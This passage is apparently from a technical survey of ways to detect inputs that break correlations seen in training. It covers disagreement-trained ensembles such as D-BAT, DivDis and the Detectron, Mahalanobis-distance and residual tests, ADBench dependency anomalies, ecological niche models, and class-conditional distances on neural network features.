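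The colour and shape networks agree about red squares and blue circles. For a red circle, one gives class 1 a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02. The average is 0.5 and most of the uncertainty is epistemic, as with the two thermometer models that relied on different readings. Each network is confident, so the confidence of just one would not show that the input is unfamiliar.

### Independent answers instead of opposite ones

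Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a related method, DivDis. It uses one network whose shared layers feed several output layers, called heads. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

L(fᵢ) is the classification loss of head i on the labelled data. MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which is zero when one head's answer tells you nothing about the other's:

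MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ]

The sum covers every pair of answers. p(a, b) is how often head i answers a while head j answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each head gives its answer overall. R penalises a head whose overall mix of answers differs from an expected mix, usually that of the training labels. Without R, a head could give every unlabelled image the same label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

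Lee and colleagues chose independence because two classifiers can give opposite answers while using the same feature. For example, a second head could identify the colour of every unlabelled image and then reverse its answer. *Agree to Disagree* objects that opposite answers are sometimes needed. If every unlabelled image is a red circle or a blue square, the shape network's answer is always the reverse of the colour network's. Their mutual information is then about 1 bit, as high as for two colour networks, so DivDis penalises the right solution.

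Which method works better depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, describe these data by their spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the shortcut gives the correct label. For a simple task with linear classifiers, they prove that D-BAT finds the correct second classifier when the ratio is 0 and the cues always conflict. A version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one at a time finds it when the ratio is 0.5 and the cues are unrelated. At 0.5, D-BAT learns a second classifier that always predicts the opposite of the first, because its loss also rewards disagreement on inputs where the cues agree.

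Benoit and colleagues saw the same pattern on images that pair a digit with a car or truck. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best ratio, and both fell towards chance as the ratio approached 1. This is a problem for monitoring because unlabelled data collected in deployment will have a ratio close to 1 if the correlation rarely breaks.

### Results when the cues always agree

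Both founding papers trained models on data in which a shortcut predicted the label perfectly. *Agree to Disagree* used coloured digits and images that pair a digit with an item of clothing or a vehicle. Lee and colleagues used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and removed every training example in which the shortcut and the label disagreed. In the CelebA results in the table, the label is whether the person's mouth is slightly open, and the shortcut is whether they are wearing lipstick.

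| Task and measure | Method | Standard training | Trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, accuracy | D-BAT | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit and clothing, accuracy | D-BAT | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digit and vehicle, accuracy | D-BAT | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | DivDis | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | DivDis | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI, worst group | DivDis | 22.8% | 71.5% |

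On the same version of Waterbirds, an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8 percent accuracy in the worst group, and Group DRO reached 47.1 percent. Both are below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

These figures are for the better of two predictors, and choosing it requires labelled examples in which the cues conflict. D-BAT used a validation set in which the shortcut was random, and DivDis used 16 labels. To choose which images to label, Lee and colleagues ranked them by how much the heads' answers differed. On the digit and vehicle images, one label chosen this way was enough to identify the better head. This is indirect evidence that the heads disagree strongly on inputs whose cues conflict.

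The unlabelled images do not have to match the test images, but D-BAT works better when they do. When D-BAT trained its models on the digits 0 to 4 and trained them to disagree on randomly coloured digits 5 to 9, accuracy still rose from 27.1 to 90.1 percent. On the vehicle task, replacing the unlabelled cars and trucks with frogs, cats and other objects reduced D-BAT's accuracy from 73.3 to 58.0 percent.

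Gains were also smaller on chest X-rays, where the shortcut is again a chest tube. For patients with a collapsed lung but no tube, DivDis raised the AUROC for diagnosing the condition from 0.717 to 0.737.

### Disagreement as an alarm

*Agree to Disagree* also measured uncertainty by training ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as unlabelled data, and then showing them images from CIFAR-100. The ordinary ensemble's confidence on these unfamiliar images was often above 90 percent, while the D-BAT ensemble's was mostly below 70 percent. On the familiar classes, the D-BAT ensemble's accuracy was 91.2 percent, compared with 92 percent for the ordinary ensemble. The paper gives no AUROC, so it does not establish how well low confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

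Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, did measure this with an earlier method. They fine-tune several copies of a trained network and teach each copy to give every unlabelled image the same arbitrary label, with a different label for each copy. For familiar images, that label usually contradicts the labelled data, so the copies learn it late. Stopping training early therefore mostly limits disagreement to images from new classes. With half of the CIFAR-10 classes treated as new, AUROC rose from 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble to 0.89. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.78 to 0.81.

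At a larger scale the benefit was less consistent. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tested ensembles of five models on ImageNet. They scored the D-BAT and DivDis ensembles by roughly how many different classes the members predicted, and an ordinary ensemble by its average confidence. On OpenImages, which here supplied photographs of unfamiliar classes, D-BAT and DivDis both had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary ensemble. On lightly corrupted photographs, both had 0.60, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary ensemble.

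Rubinstein and colleagues' own method encourages models to disagree on difficult training images, so it needs no separate unlabelled data. The version that best detected light corruption had an AUROC of 0.68 but classified only 1.0 percent of normal images correctly. Its five models gave five different answers to practically every image, normal or corrupted. With a milder setting, the method kept 82.9 percent accuracy and detected OpenImages with an AUROC of 0.94, no better than D-BAT or DivDis.

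A different approach is to measure how easily models can learn to disagree. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents the Detectron, a test that trains new classifiers to fit the training labels while contradicting a deployed model on a small batch of new inputs. For a batch of n inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so contradicting the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. The test trains other classifiers in the same way with batches of fresh ordinary inputs, and it raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is higher than on 95 percent of the ordinary batches.

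In the thermometer example, a classifier can easily change its answer at (1, −1) without fitting the training data any worse, but not at (1, 1). A batch of broken pairs should therefore produce more disagreement than an ordinary batch. Using 10 tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, Ginsberg and colleagues detected the change in 97 percent of trials, while ordinary ensembles detected it in 10 to 14 percent. In heart-disease records for 10 patients from a different health system, the better version of their test detected the change in 45 percent of trials, and the better ordinary ensemble in 13 percent. Training for too long ruins the comparison, because the classifiers learn to contradict ordinary batches too.

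None of these tests isolates a broken correlation between familiar cues. The closest evidence comes from *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, where ensembles learned from digits whose colour perfectly indicated the class. The members gave fully confident but conflicting answers on virtually all test images. This kind of disagreement appeared only when the colour shortcut was strong.

### Finding inputs that contain the break

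The proof for D-BAT depends on unlabelled inputs in which the cues conflict. If all the unlabelled images are red squares and blue circles, training doesn't push the second network to use shape. An engineer could create conflicts in a table of sensor readings by shuffling one column. Shuffling makes the cues independent, which suits DivDis better than D-BAT. Creating conflicts in photographs is harder because someone has to know which parts to recombine.

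Recent methods use existing unlabelled data or generate their own. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains heads to develop different biases on unlabelled data that contain outliers, then flags inputs on which the heads disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs a random 30 percent of the training images and encourages its heads to differ on them, while training them to label the clean images correctly. But a blurred image of a waterbird on a lake still contains both the bird and the lake, so the heads could learn to disagree about blurred images without learning to separate the two cues.

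### More possible rules than predictors

If the training data contains only red squares in class 1 and blue circles in the other class, four rules fit it: use colour, use shape, require both red and square for class 1, or accept either. With four binary cues that always agree in training, there are 14 unseen combinations and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to label them. A small ensemble can represent only a few of these labellings.

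Lee and colleagues tested four cues with images made of four parts, each from a different dataset and sufficient to predict the label. They measured how well the best head classified by each part alone, where chance is 50 percent. The accuracies were 98, 67, 63 and 52 percent with two heads, and 99, 75, 66 and 53 percent with four. Neither version made much use of the fourth part, a CIFAR photograph, so the heads would probably disagree little if only that part conflicted with the others.

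Adding predictors does not reliably help. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n test inputs there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that are all no more accurate than chance and of which any two agree on at most half of the inputs. In their Waterbirds experiment, the best worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1 percent when they increased the number of D-BAT networks from two to five.

### Disagreement for the wrong reason

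Predictors can also disagree without using different cues. Suppose all the unlabelled images have a watermark and the training images do not. The second network could classify by colour and reverse its answer whenever it detects the watermark. It would fit the training labels and contradict the first network on every unlabelled image without using shape. After deployment, both networks would give the same answer for a red circle without a watermark, so there would be no alarm. *Agree to Disagree* acknowledges that D-BAT fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning another feature. Larger networks learn such shortcuts more easily and needed a smaller α. Across the experiments, the best α ranged from 1 to 0.000001.

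The network's architecture also affects which cue the second predictor finds. Benoit and colleagues kept the training images fixed and built two sets of unlabelled images for D-BAT. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2 percent accuracy and a ResNet-18 reached 56.7 percent. With the other, the fully connected network reached 55.4 percent and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0 percent. A combination of network and unlabelled data that worked on one problem therefore may not work on another.

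Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the Detectron's loss is not Bayes consistent. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, minimising it can fail to produce the best combination of agreement on training data and disagreement on new data. D-BAT's loss also lacks a consistency guarantee. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss with this guarantee, and it made shift tests like the Detectron more sensitive.

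The amount of disagreement is also hard to interpret as epistemic uncertainty. Young shows that in an ordinary ensemble of linear models, the variance between members can be too large or too small by any factor, because it depends on the size of the random starting weights. Training for disagreement adds another arbitrary setting, α. The colour and shape networks disagree almost completely about a red circle even if an engineer has good independent reason to believe that shape determines the label.

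## Testing an input against the training correlations

A detector can compare each new input directly with the training inputs, without using the model's answers. It flags the pair (1, −1) whether the classifier uses both thermometers or only one, and it needs no labels or second predictor. But it can't distinguish a harmful break in the correlation from a harmless one, because it has no information about which inputs the model relies on.

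### The Mahalanobis distance

Let x be a new input, μ the average training input and S the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

The inverse matrix is easier to understand through the principal components, which are the eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on of S. The training data have variance λᵢ along vᵢ, and S is the sum of the matrices λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ. Inverting S replaces each λᵢ with 1/λᵢ, so

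D² = Σᵢ (vᵢ·(x − μ))² / λᵢ

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the mean along one component. The thermometer readings have a variance of 1.99 along the sum direction and 0.01 along the difference direction, so D² is 2/1.99, or about 1, at (1, 1) and 2/0.01 = 200 at (1, −1). D² does not shrink as training data accumulate, unlike the epistemic variance in Bayesian regression.

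If the training inputs follow a joint normal distribution, the terms are squares of independent standard normal variables, and their total, the squared distance, follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are inputs. With two inputs, the probability that the squared distance exceeds a value t is e^(−t/2), so 99 percent of ordinary pairs have a squared distance below 9.2.

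The threshold has to match the number of inputs. Etherington (2019), in *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, shows that the median squared distance is about 1.4 with two inputs and 7.3 with eight. With two inputs, only 2.5 percent of ordinary pairs exceed 7.3. Etherington also corrects the use of one degree of freedom too few, an error that had spread from a 1993 ecology paper into later studies and software. For the thermometers, this error would lower the threshold from 9.2 to 6.6 and flag 3.6 percent of ordinary pairs instead of 1 percent.

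### How strong the correlation must be

The pair (1, −1) is easy to detect because its readings disagree. If the two readings become independent, many pairs will still agree by chance, and no detector that examines one pair at a time can catch those. The strength of the original correlation determines how serious this problem is.

Suppose both readings are standard normal with correlation ρ in training, and the anomaly score is the gap |A − B|. The difference A − B has variance 2(1 − ρ) for ordinary pairs and 2 for independent ones. An ordinary gap is therefore √(2(1 − ρ))·|Z₁| and a broken one is √2·|Z₂|, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The AUROC is the probability that the broken gap is larger, which is the probability that

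|Z₁| / |Z₂| < 1/√(1 − ρ)

Plot |Z₂| on the horizontal axis and |Z₁| on the vertical axis. Two independent standard normal variables have no preferred direction, so the angle between the horizontal axis and the line from the origin to this point is uniformly distributed between 0 and π/2. The ratio |Z₁|/|Z₂| is the tangent of that angle. Hence

AUROC = (2/π) arctan(1/√(1 − ρ))

D² can also serve as the score in place of the gap, and a similar calculation gives it an AUROC of 1 − √((1 − ρ²)/(4 − ρ²)). The best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a pair is under independence and under the training distribution.

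| Correlation in training | Gap | Mahalanobis distance | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even the best score is not much better than chance. The gap would reach an AUROC of 0.99 only with a correlation of about 0.99975. Examining many inputs at once can reveal weaker breaks, because one can then estimate the new correlation.

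The Mahalanobis distance does worse than the gap because it also increases when the sum is extreme. Extreme sums become rarer when the readings become independent, so this part of the score adds noise. The likelihood ratio is equivalent to the difference's term in D² minus the sum's term. This makes it the best detector of this particular break but a very bad detector of anything else. For example, it would rank (10, 10), where both readings are far outside the training range, as less suspicious than any ordinary pair.

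### Hotelling's statistic and the residual

Engineers who monitor industrial processes often calculate separate statistics for the components with large and small variances. They keep the principal components that account for most of the variance and compute Hotelling's T², the part of D² that comes from those components. For the remaining components, they add up the squared distances without dividing by the variances. This sum, called the squared residual or reconstruction error, measures how much of the input is lost when it is rebuilt from only the kept components.

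For the thermometers, the sum direction accounts for 99.5 percent of the variance, so a monitor would keep that component and drop the difference:

| Pair | Hotelling's T² | Squared residual | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| (10, 10) | 100.5 | 0 | 100.5 |

The squared residual averages 0.01 in training, so a value of 2 is unusually high. D² is high for both unusual pairs, but the squared residual and Hotelling's T² together distinguish (1, −1), which breaks the correlation, from (10, 10), which follows it to an extreme. Hotelling's T² alone would not detect the break.

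When the dropped components have very different variances, the unscaled residual can be small even for an input that is highly unusual along one of them. Suppose two of these variances are 0.01 and 0.0001. A departure of 0.1 along the second component is 10 standard deviations and adds 100 to D². It adds only 0.01 to the squared residual, the same as an ordinary departure of one standard deviation along the first.

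*Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) uses an adjustable weighting. It scores an example by how much removing it reduces a dataset's diversity. For small values of a setting q, the score is approximately a sum over components with weights proportional to λ^(q − 1). These weights are close to those in D² when q is near 0, and become nearly equal to one another as q approaches 1. The paper's rule sets q to its minimum of 0.1 when one component accounts for at least 95 percent of the total, so the score puts most weight on low-variance directions when the data are highly concentrated. On 148 datasets of image and text features, it had the best average rank of 12 methods. The anomalies there were mostly unfamiliar classes or defects, so the result does not measure how well the score detects broken correlations.

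### Predicting each input from the others

A correlation can also be tested by predicting each input from the rest and checking the errors. The best linear prediction of thermometer A from B is 0.99B, and its error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.99²) = 0.14. The error is a negligible 0.01 at (1, 1), but 1.99, or 14 standard deviations, at (1, −1).

With two thermometers, the error is equally large whichever one is predicted from the other, so it cannot be used to tell which is faulty. A third thermometer can help. Suppose all three have pairwise correlations of 0.99 and read 1, −1 and 1. Predicting each from the other two gives an error of 16 standard deviations for the second thermometer and 8 for each of the others, whose predictions are wrong only because they depend partly on the faulty reading.

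Linear predictions use only the information in the covariance matrix, but they show how strongly each input depends on the others. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of an input's variance that the others explain. The factor of about 50 in the regression analysis is the variance inflation factor for each of the two thermometers.

Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, use this factor to decide which variables to remove before computing Mahalanobis distances. They developed the method for a tissue paper machine that recorded 119 relevant variables every second. Some directions in the data had almost no variance, which makes inverting the covariance matrix unreliable. Their method therefore removes the variable with the largest factor, recalculates the factors,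 and repeats until all are below 5.

This solves the numerical problem but can discard the correlations that are most useful for detection. The rule would remove one of the two thermometers, leaving the detector with a single reading of 1 or −1. A factor below 5 means that no two remaining variables have a correlation above 0.89. By the formula above, the gap between two such variables has an AUROC of at most 0.80 when they become independent. Tonini and colleagues found that their method outperformed existing ones on public datasets, so the loss may matter little for faults that also change the remaining variables. However, the rule removes the data needed to detect disagreement between redundant sensors.

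### Curved relationships

A covariance matrix describes only linear relationships. For example, a heating and cooling system might draw power in proportion to the square of A, because it works harder when the room is too warm or too cold. After standardisation, the power reading is (A² − 1)/√2. A completely determines this reading, but the correlation between them is zero.

The power should be 2.12 at A = 2 and −0.71 at A = 0. The pair (0, 2.12) breaks this relationship, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 4.5. The legitimate pair (2, 2.12) has a squared distance of 8.5, so the detector ranks the legitimate pair as more anomalous.

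A flexible model that predicts power from temperature would catch the broken pair, since it would predict −0.71 and the actual reading is 2.12. A model that predicts temperature from power would miss it, because a power reading of 2.12 occurs at temperatures of 2 and −2, which average to 0, the temperature in the broken pair. A detector that compares inputs with their predicted averages therefore has to predict in both directions or model the full range of likely values.

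Autoencoders are neural networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. They extend reconstruction error to curved relationships. An autoencoder trained on ordinary readings could learn to compress temperature and power into one number, and would then rebuild (0, 2.12) badly. But if it has too much capacity, it may learn to copy any input accurately, including inputs that break the training correlations.

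Nearest-neighbour methods need no model of the relationship between inputs. The kNN detector scores an input by its distance to its k-th closest training example, where k is a small number chosen in advance. This works well for a pair of readings, but many unrelated inputs can hide a broken correlation. If the data include 50 unrelated standardised readings, those alone contribute about 100 to the squared distance between two random examples. The disagreement at (1, −1) adds only about 2 to that distance, but it adds 200 to the Mahalanobis distance, which normally averages about 52.

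A detector can also estimate the joint probability density and flag inputs where it is low. Deep generative models do this, but on images they sometimes assign higher likelihood to anomalies than to normal examples. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tested 47 tabular datasets and found this failure consistently rare. It attributes the difference to the lower dimensionality and weaker correlations of tables, so the failure may be more common in sensor data with many strongly correlated channels.

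### Estimating the covariance from limited data

The calculations so far assume that the covariance matrix is known. In practice, engineers estimate it from training data. The smallest estimated variances affect D² most because the formula divides by them. If there are fewer training examples than inputs, some directions appear to have no variance, and the matrix has no inverse.

Even with enough training examples to invert the covariance matrix, D² can be badly inflated. Suppose there are 50 normally distributed input variables and 100 training examples. With the true covariance matrix, D² averages 50 for new ordinary examples, and 99 percent of the values fall below the chi-squared threshold of 76. With the estimated matrix, the average is about 104, and about 83 percent of the values exceed 76. With two variables and 50 training examples, the average is 2.17 instead of 2, so the chi-squared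 threshold is nearly correct.

One remedy is to add a small constant to every variance. This stabilises the distance but makes it less sensitive to broken correlations. Adding 0.1 in the thermometer example reduces the squared distance at (1, −1) from 200 to 18.

Errors in the training data also make broken correlations harder to detect. If the thermometers were unrelated in just 1 percent of the training pairs, the variance of A − B would double from 0.02 to 0.04 and the squared distance at (1, −1) would fall to 100. Robust methods reduce this effect by using only part of the data. For example, the minimum covariance determinant method searches for the subset, usually just over half of the data, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This is roughly the most compact group of examples.

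*Mahalanobis distances for ecological niche modelling and outlier detection* (Etherington, 2021) tested two such methods on an invented species whose preferred temperature and rainfall were known exactly. With clean data, the ordinary covariance estimate did noticeably better only with fewer than about 50 records. When some of 100 records contained errors, the robust methods generally did better. However, they can also discard valid records from rarely sampled conditions, so a monitor built this way may raise false alarms whenever those conditions return. Etherington recommends keeping a smaller share of the data if errors are the main concern and a larger share if uneven sampling is.

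### Dependency anomalies in ADBench

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, compared 30 anomaly detectors on 57 datasets and included a test built specifically around broken dependence. The test uses a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other separately from their individual distributions. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) had introduced a similar test, based on this factorisation of the joint density:

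f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) · … · f_d(x_d) · c(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

Here fᵢ is the density of feature i alone, Fᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability of a value no higher than xᵢ, and c is the copula density. If the features are independent, c equals 1 everywhere. For the thermometers, c is about 12 at (1, 1) and less than 10⁻⁴² at (1, −1).

Han and colleagues discarded each dataset's original anomalies and estimated the distribution of every feature from the normal examples. They also fitted a vine copula, which models the dependence among many features by combining functions of two variables. They then created dependency anomalies by setting the copula to complete independence and drawing new examples. In these examples, each feature keeps roughly its normal distribution, but all the relationships between features disappear. The loss of every relationship is easier to detect than a break in one among many,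 although in datasets with weak correlations the anomalies will still look much like normal examples.

Among 14 unsupervised detectors tested on 47 datasets, kNN had the best average rank on dependency anomalies. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, came second. Both compare combinations of values and can follow curved relationships. Three other detectors, HBOS, COPOD and ECOD, treat each feature independently, so they get little signal from these anomalies. In the thermometer example, summing the squared readings also ignores the correlation and gives an AUROC of only 0.58. This is slightly better than chance because ordinary readings are usually both small or both large, while independent pairs more often contain at least one large reading.

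Most of the detectors that used labelled examples of dependency anomalies did worse than kNN, which used no labels. Han and colleagues suggest that a limited set of labelled anomalies can't cover all the forms they take. A detector trained on some kinds of broken relationship may therefore miss others. One label-using detector that did better was XGBOD, which combines the scores of several unsupervised detectors with a trained classifier. It matched or beat kNN when it had enough labels.

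### Results on real anomalies in tables

The ranking changes when the same datasets keep their original anomalies. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) gives average AUROCs for 17 detectors on 47 ADBench datasets. LOF, the runner-up on dependency anomalies, scored 0.658, while kNN scored 0.729 and COPOD, ECOD and HBOS scored slightly higher, between 0.743 and 0.748. These last three ignore relationships between features, so they would not do so well if most of the anomalies consisted only of broken correlations. Many of the anomalies probably have unusual individual values, so a high average on ADBench is weak evidence that a detector can recognise unusual combinations.

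ADBench also generates three other kinds of anomaly: local ones, which differ from their close neighbours; global ones, which are spread across the whole range; and clustered ones, which resemble one another. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) put equal numbers of all four kinds into 41 datasets, and the ranking of detectors changed. The best were kNN, isolation forest and SOD, which looks for outliers in different subsets of the features. Mixed datasets were harder than those with one kind of anomaly, because a method suited to one kind may miss another.

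Several newer detectors are designed to do well on every kind of anomaly. In *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement*, Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly move each example towards denser regions of the data and score it by the total distance it moves. The 
point (1, −1) would have to move to the line where the thermometers agree, while (1, 1) would hardly move. *Investigating Mask-aware Prototype Learning for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2025) creates dependency anomalies in the same way as ADBench and reports that its detector beat the next-best method on them by a wide margin.

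*uLEAD-TabPFN* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests relationships by predicting features from one another. It first learns linear combinations of the original features that are easy to predict from each other. It then predicts each combination from the rest using TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from a set of example rows without further training. A small network estimates how large each prediction error normally is for that input. The anomaly score is the average of the squared errors, each divided by its expected variance, so an error of a given size raises the score more where predictions are usually precise.

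Lu and colleagues trained on normal examples only and tested on all 57 ADBench datasets. The table gives average AUROC:

| Features in the dataset | Number of datasets | Lu and colleagues | kNN | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 24 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.901 |
| 21 to 100 | 18 | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.790 |
| More than 100 | 15 | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.719 |
| All | 57 | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.815 |

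The method beat kNN on datasets with more than 20 features, as one would expect if unrelated features make broken relationships harder to detect from nearest-neighbour distances. It did worse than kNN on datasets with fewer features, and about as well overall.

The method's largest success was on Wilt, a dataset in which the anomalies are diseased trees in satellite images. The five features describe colour and texture. The method reached an AUROC of 0.975, while most comparison methods were below 0.75. Lu and colleagues attribute this to relationships between features that differ between diseased and healthy trees.

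The method's performance depends on which features it predicts. When Lu and colleagues predicted the original Wilt features from one another instead of using learned combinations, AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Across all datasets with up to 100 features, the same change reduced the average from 0.832 to 0.720. The advantage of the learned combinations seems to come from their tighter relationships. In Wilt, the other features explained 65 percent of the variance of an original feature on average, compared with 99 percent for the learned combinations. As with the two thermometers, a departure from a tighter relationship is easier to detect. The advantage probably does not come from discarding irrelevant information, because for these datasets the method learns as many combinations as there are features.

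### Climate variables and species distributions

Ecologists use species distribution models to predict where a species can live. The correlations among these models' climate variables differ between regions and can change with the climate.

ExDet, the tool that Mesgaran and colleagues tried on *Acacia cyclops*, first checks whether each climate variable is within its range in the reference data. If they all are, it divides the input's Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean by the largest such distance in the reference data. A ratio above 1 indicates a new combination of values. With 10,000 thermometer pairs, the largest squared distance would typically be about 19, so (1, −1) would have a ratio of about 10 using squared distances. ExDet also identifies which variables contribute most to the novelty, and for *Acacia cyclops* these varied from place to place.

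This rule treats the reference data as an ellipse around their mean. If the points form a curve, an input in the empty area inside the bend can be close to the mean and appear familiar. Measuring the distance to the nearest reference point avoids this problem but requires a separate distance cutoff.

Engler and Rödder (2012), in *Disentangling Interpolation and Extrapolation Uncertainties in Ecologial Niche Models*, use prediction errors to map where correlations between climate variables break. They fit a straight line between each pair of variables in the training region and use it to predict one variable from the other elsewhere. Where the errors exceed their range in the training region, the relationship has probably changed and the species model may be unreliable. They demonstrate the method on two related species of North American salamander, using five climate variables.

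Testing variables in pairs can miss relationships among three or more of them. The five variables include the hottest month's maximum temperature, the coldest month's minimum, and the annual temperature range, which is the difference between them. Suppose the maximum and minimum are uncorrelated and equally variable. At a place where the maximum is one standard deviation above average and the minimum is one below, the range should be 1.41 standard deviations above average. If a data error made the range exactly average, predicting it from either temperature alone would give an error of only one standard deviation of that prediction's usual error. Predicting it from both temperatures would expose the mistake.

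Engler and Rödder also point out that removing a correlated variable from a model does not remove the model's dependence on the correlation. Suppose winter cold limits a species, but the model uses only summer heat because the two were correlated in the training region. The model fails where that correlation changes, and a detector would have to monitor winter temperature as well to detect the change. Similarly, if a heating model uses only thermometer B, readings from B alone cannot show that B no longer agrees with A.

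Detecting a changed correlation does not show how much it harms predictions. Chen, Liang and Feng measured this harm in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, using simulations with three correlated predictors. They fitted a general linear model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 1,000 examples. They then changed the correlation between two predictors to values from −0.9 to 0.9, shifted one predictor beyond its training range, or did both. They tested three true relationships of increasing complexity and three levels of correlation in training, repeating each setting 1,000 times.

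Prediction errors roughly doubled when the correlation between predictors changed by more than 0.9, for example from 0.9 to below zero, or when one predictor increased by 40% of its training range. A changed correlation increased errors most when the predictors had been strongly correlated in training and the true relationship was complex. This agrees with the analysis of regression, in which a strong correlation between inputs makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

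Shifts in the predictors and changes in their correlation affected the linear model less than the random forest. When training correlations were below 0.7, the linear model's errors less than doubled for shifts of up to 0.6 times the training range, however much the correlation changed. The limit for the random forest was 0.3. With stronger training correlations, the limits fell to 0.4 for the linear model and 0.2 for the random forest, and the random forest's limit held only if the correlation changed by less than 0.9. Random forests perform especially poorly outside the training range because their predictions stop changing once a predictor passes its largest training value.

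The comparison favoured the linear model, however, because Chen and colleagues gave it exactly the terms used to generate the data, including the squares and products. They recommend it over the random forest only when the true predictors and the form of their effects are known. A linear model with a missing or incorrect term could make large errors at new combinations of inputs.

The simulations also suggest that a detector can respond well before the errors become serious. If the correlation between two standard normal predictors falls from 0.9 to 0.5, less than half the change that doubled the errors, the gap between the predictors distinguishes new pairs from old ones with an AUROC of 0.73. If the correlation falls from 0.9 to −0.9, twice the change that doubled the errors, the AUROC is 0.86.

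## Testing correlations among a network's learned features

When the input is a photograph, the correlations among its raw pixels have little to do with what the picture shows. Most image detectors therefore test a neural network's internal features, the numbers it computes before its answer. A detector can then flag a combination such as fur with wheels, but only if the network still represents both.

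### From pixels to features

A Mahalanobis distance computed on raw pixels mainly measures unusual fine detail. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the low-variance directions of photographs are mostly fine-grained patterns. The distance would flag random noise but could miss a boat in a car park, which has about as much fine detail as a boat on water. The boat can also appear anywhere in the picture, so no fixed pair of pixels represents "boat" and "water". Even deep generative models of pixels sometimes assign higher likelihoods to anomalies than to normal images. Size is also a problem, though a lesser one. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its covariance matrix has more than 11 billion distinct entries.

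A classifier's last layer before the logits is much smaller than its input. In ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, this layer has 2,048 features, with about 2 million distinct variances and covariances. The network averages each feature over all positions, so a boat raises roughly the same features wherever it appears. The correlation between boats and water therefore appears as a correlation among features, although a single feature rarely corresponds to one nameable thing. But the network learned these features to separate its classes, and training did not reward preserving any other information.

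### Mahalanobis distance to each class

Suppose a network has one feature for fur and one for wheels. Animals average (3, 0) and vehicles average (0, 3). Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. If the classes are equally common, the two features have an overall correlation of −0.69, because animals have fur and vehicles have wheels. A furry object with wheels, at (3, 3), breaks this correlation even though each value is ordinary on its own.

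*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the usual test, which measures the distance from an input's features z to the nearest class average μₖ:

MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

score = the smallest MDₖ(z) over all classes k

All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (zᵢ − μₖ)(zᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ over the training examples, where μₖ is the average for example i's own class. A typical animal scores 0, and the furry object with wheels scores 9.

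If the network also has 1,000 features unrelated to the class, they add about 1,000 to every ordinary input's score, give or take 45. That variation hides a difference of 9. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, remove it by subtracting a second distance:

RMDₖ(z) = MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z)

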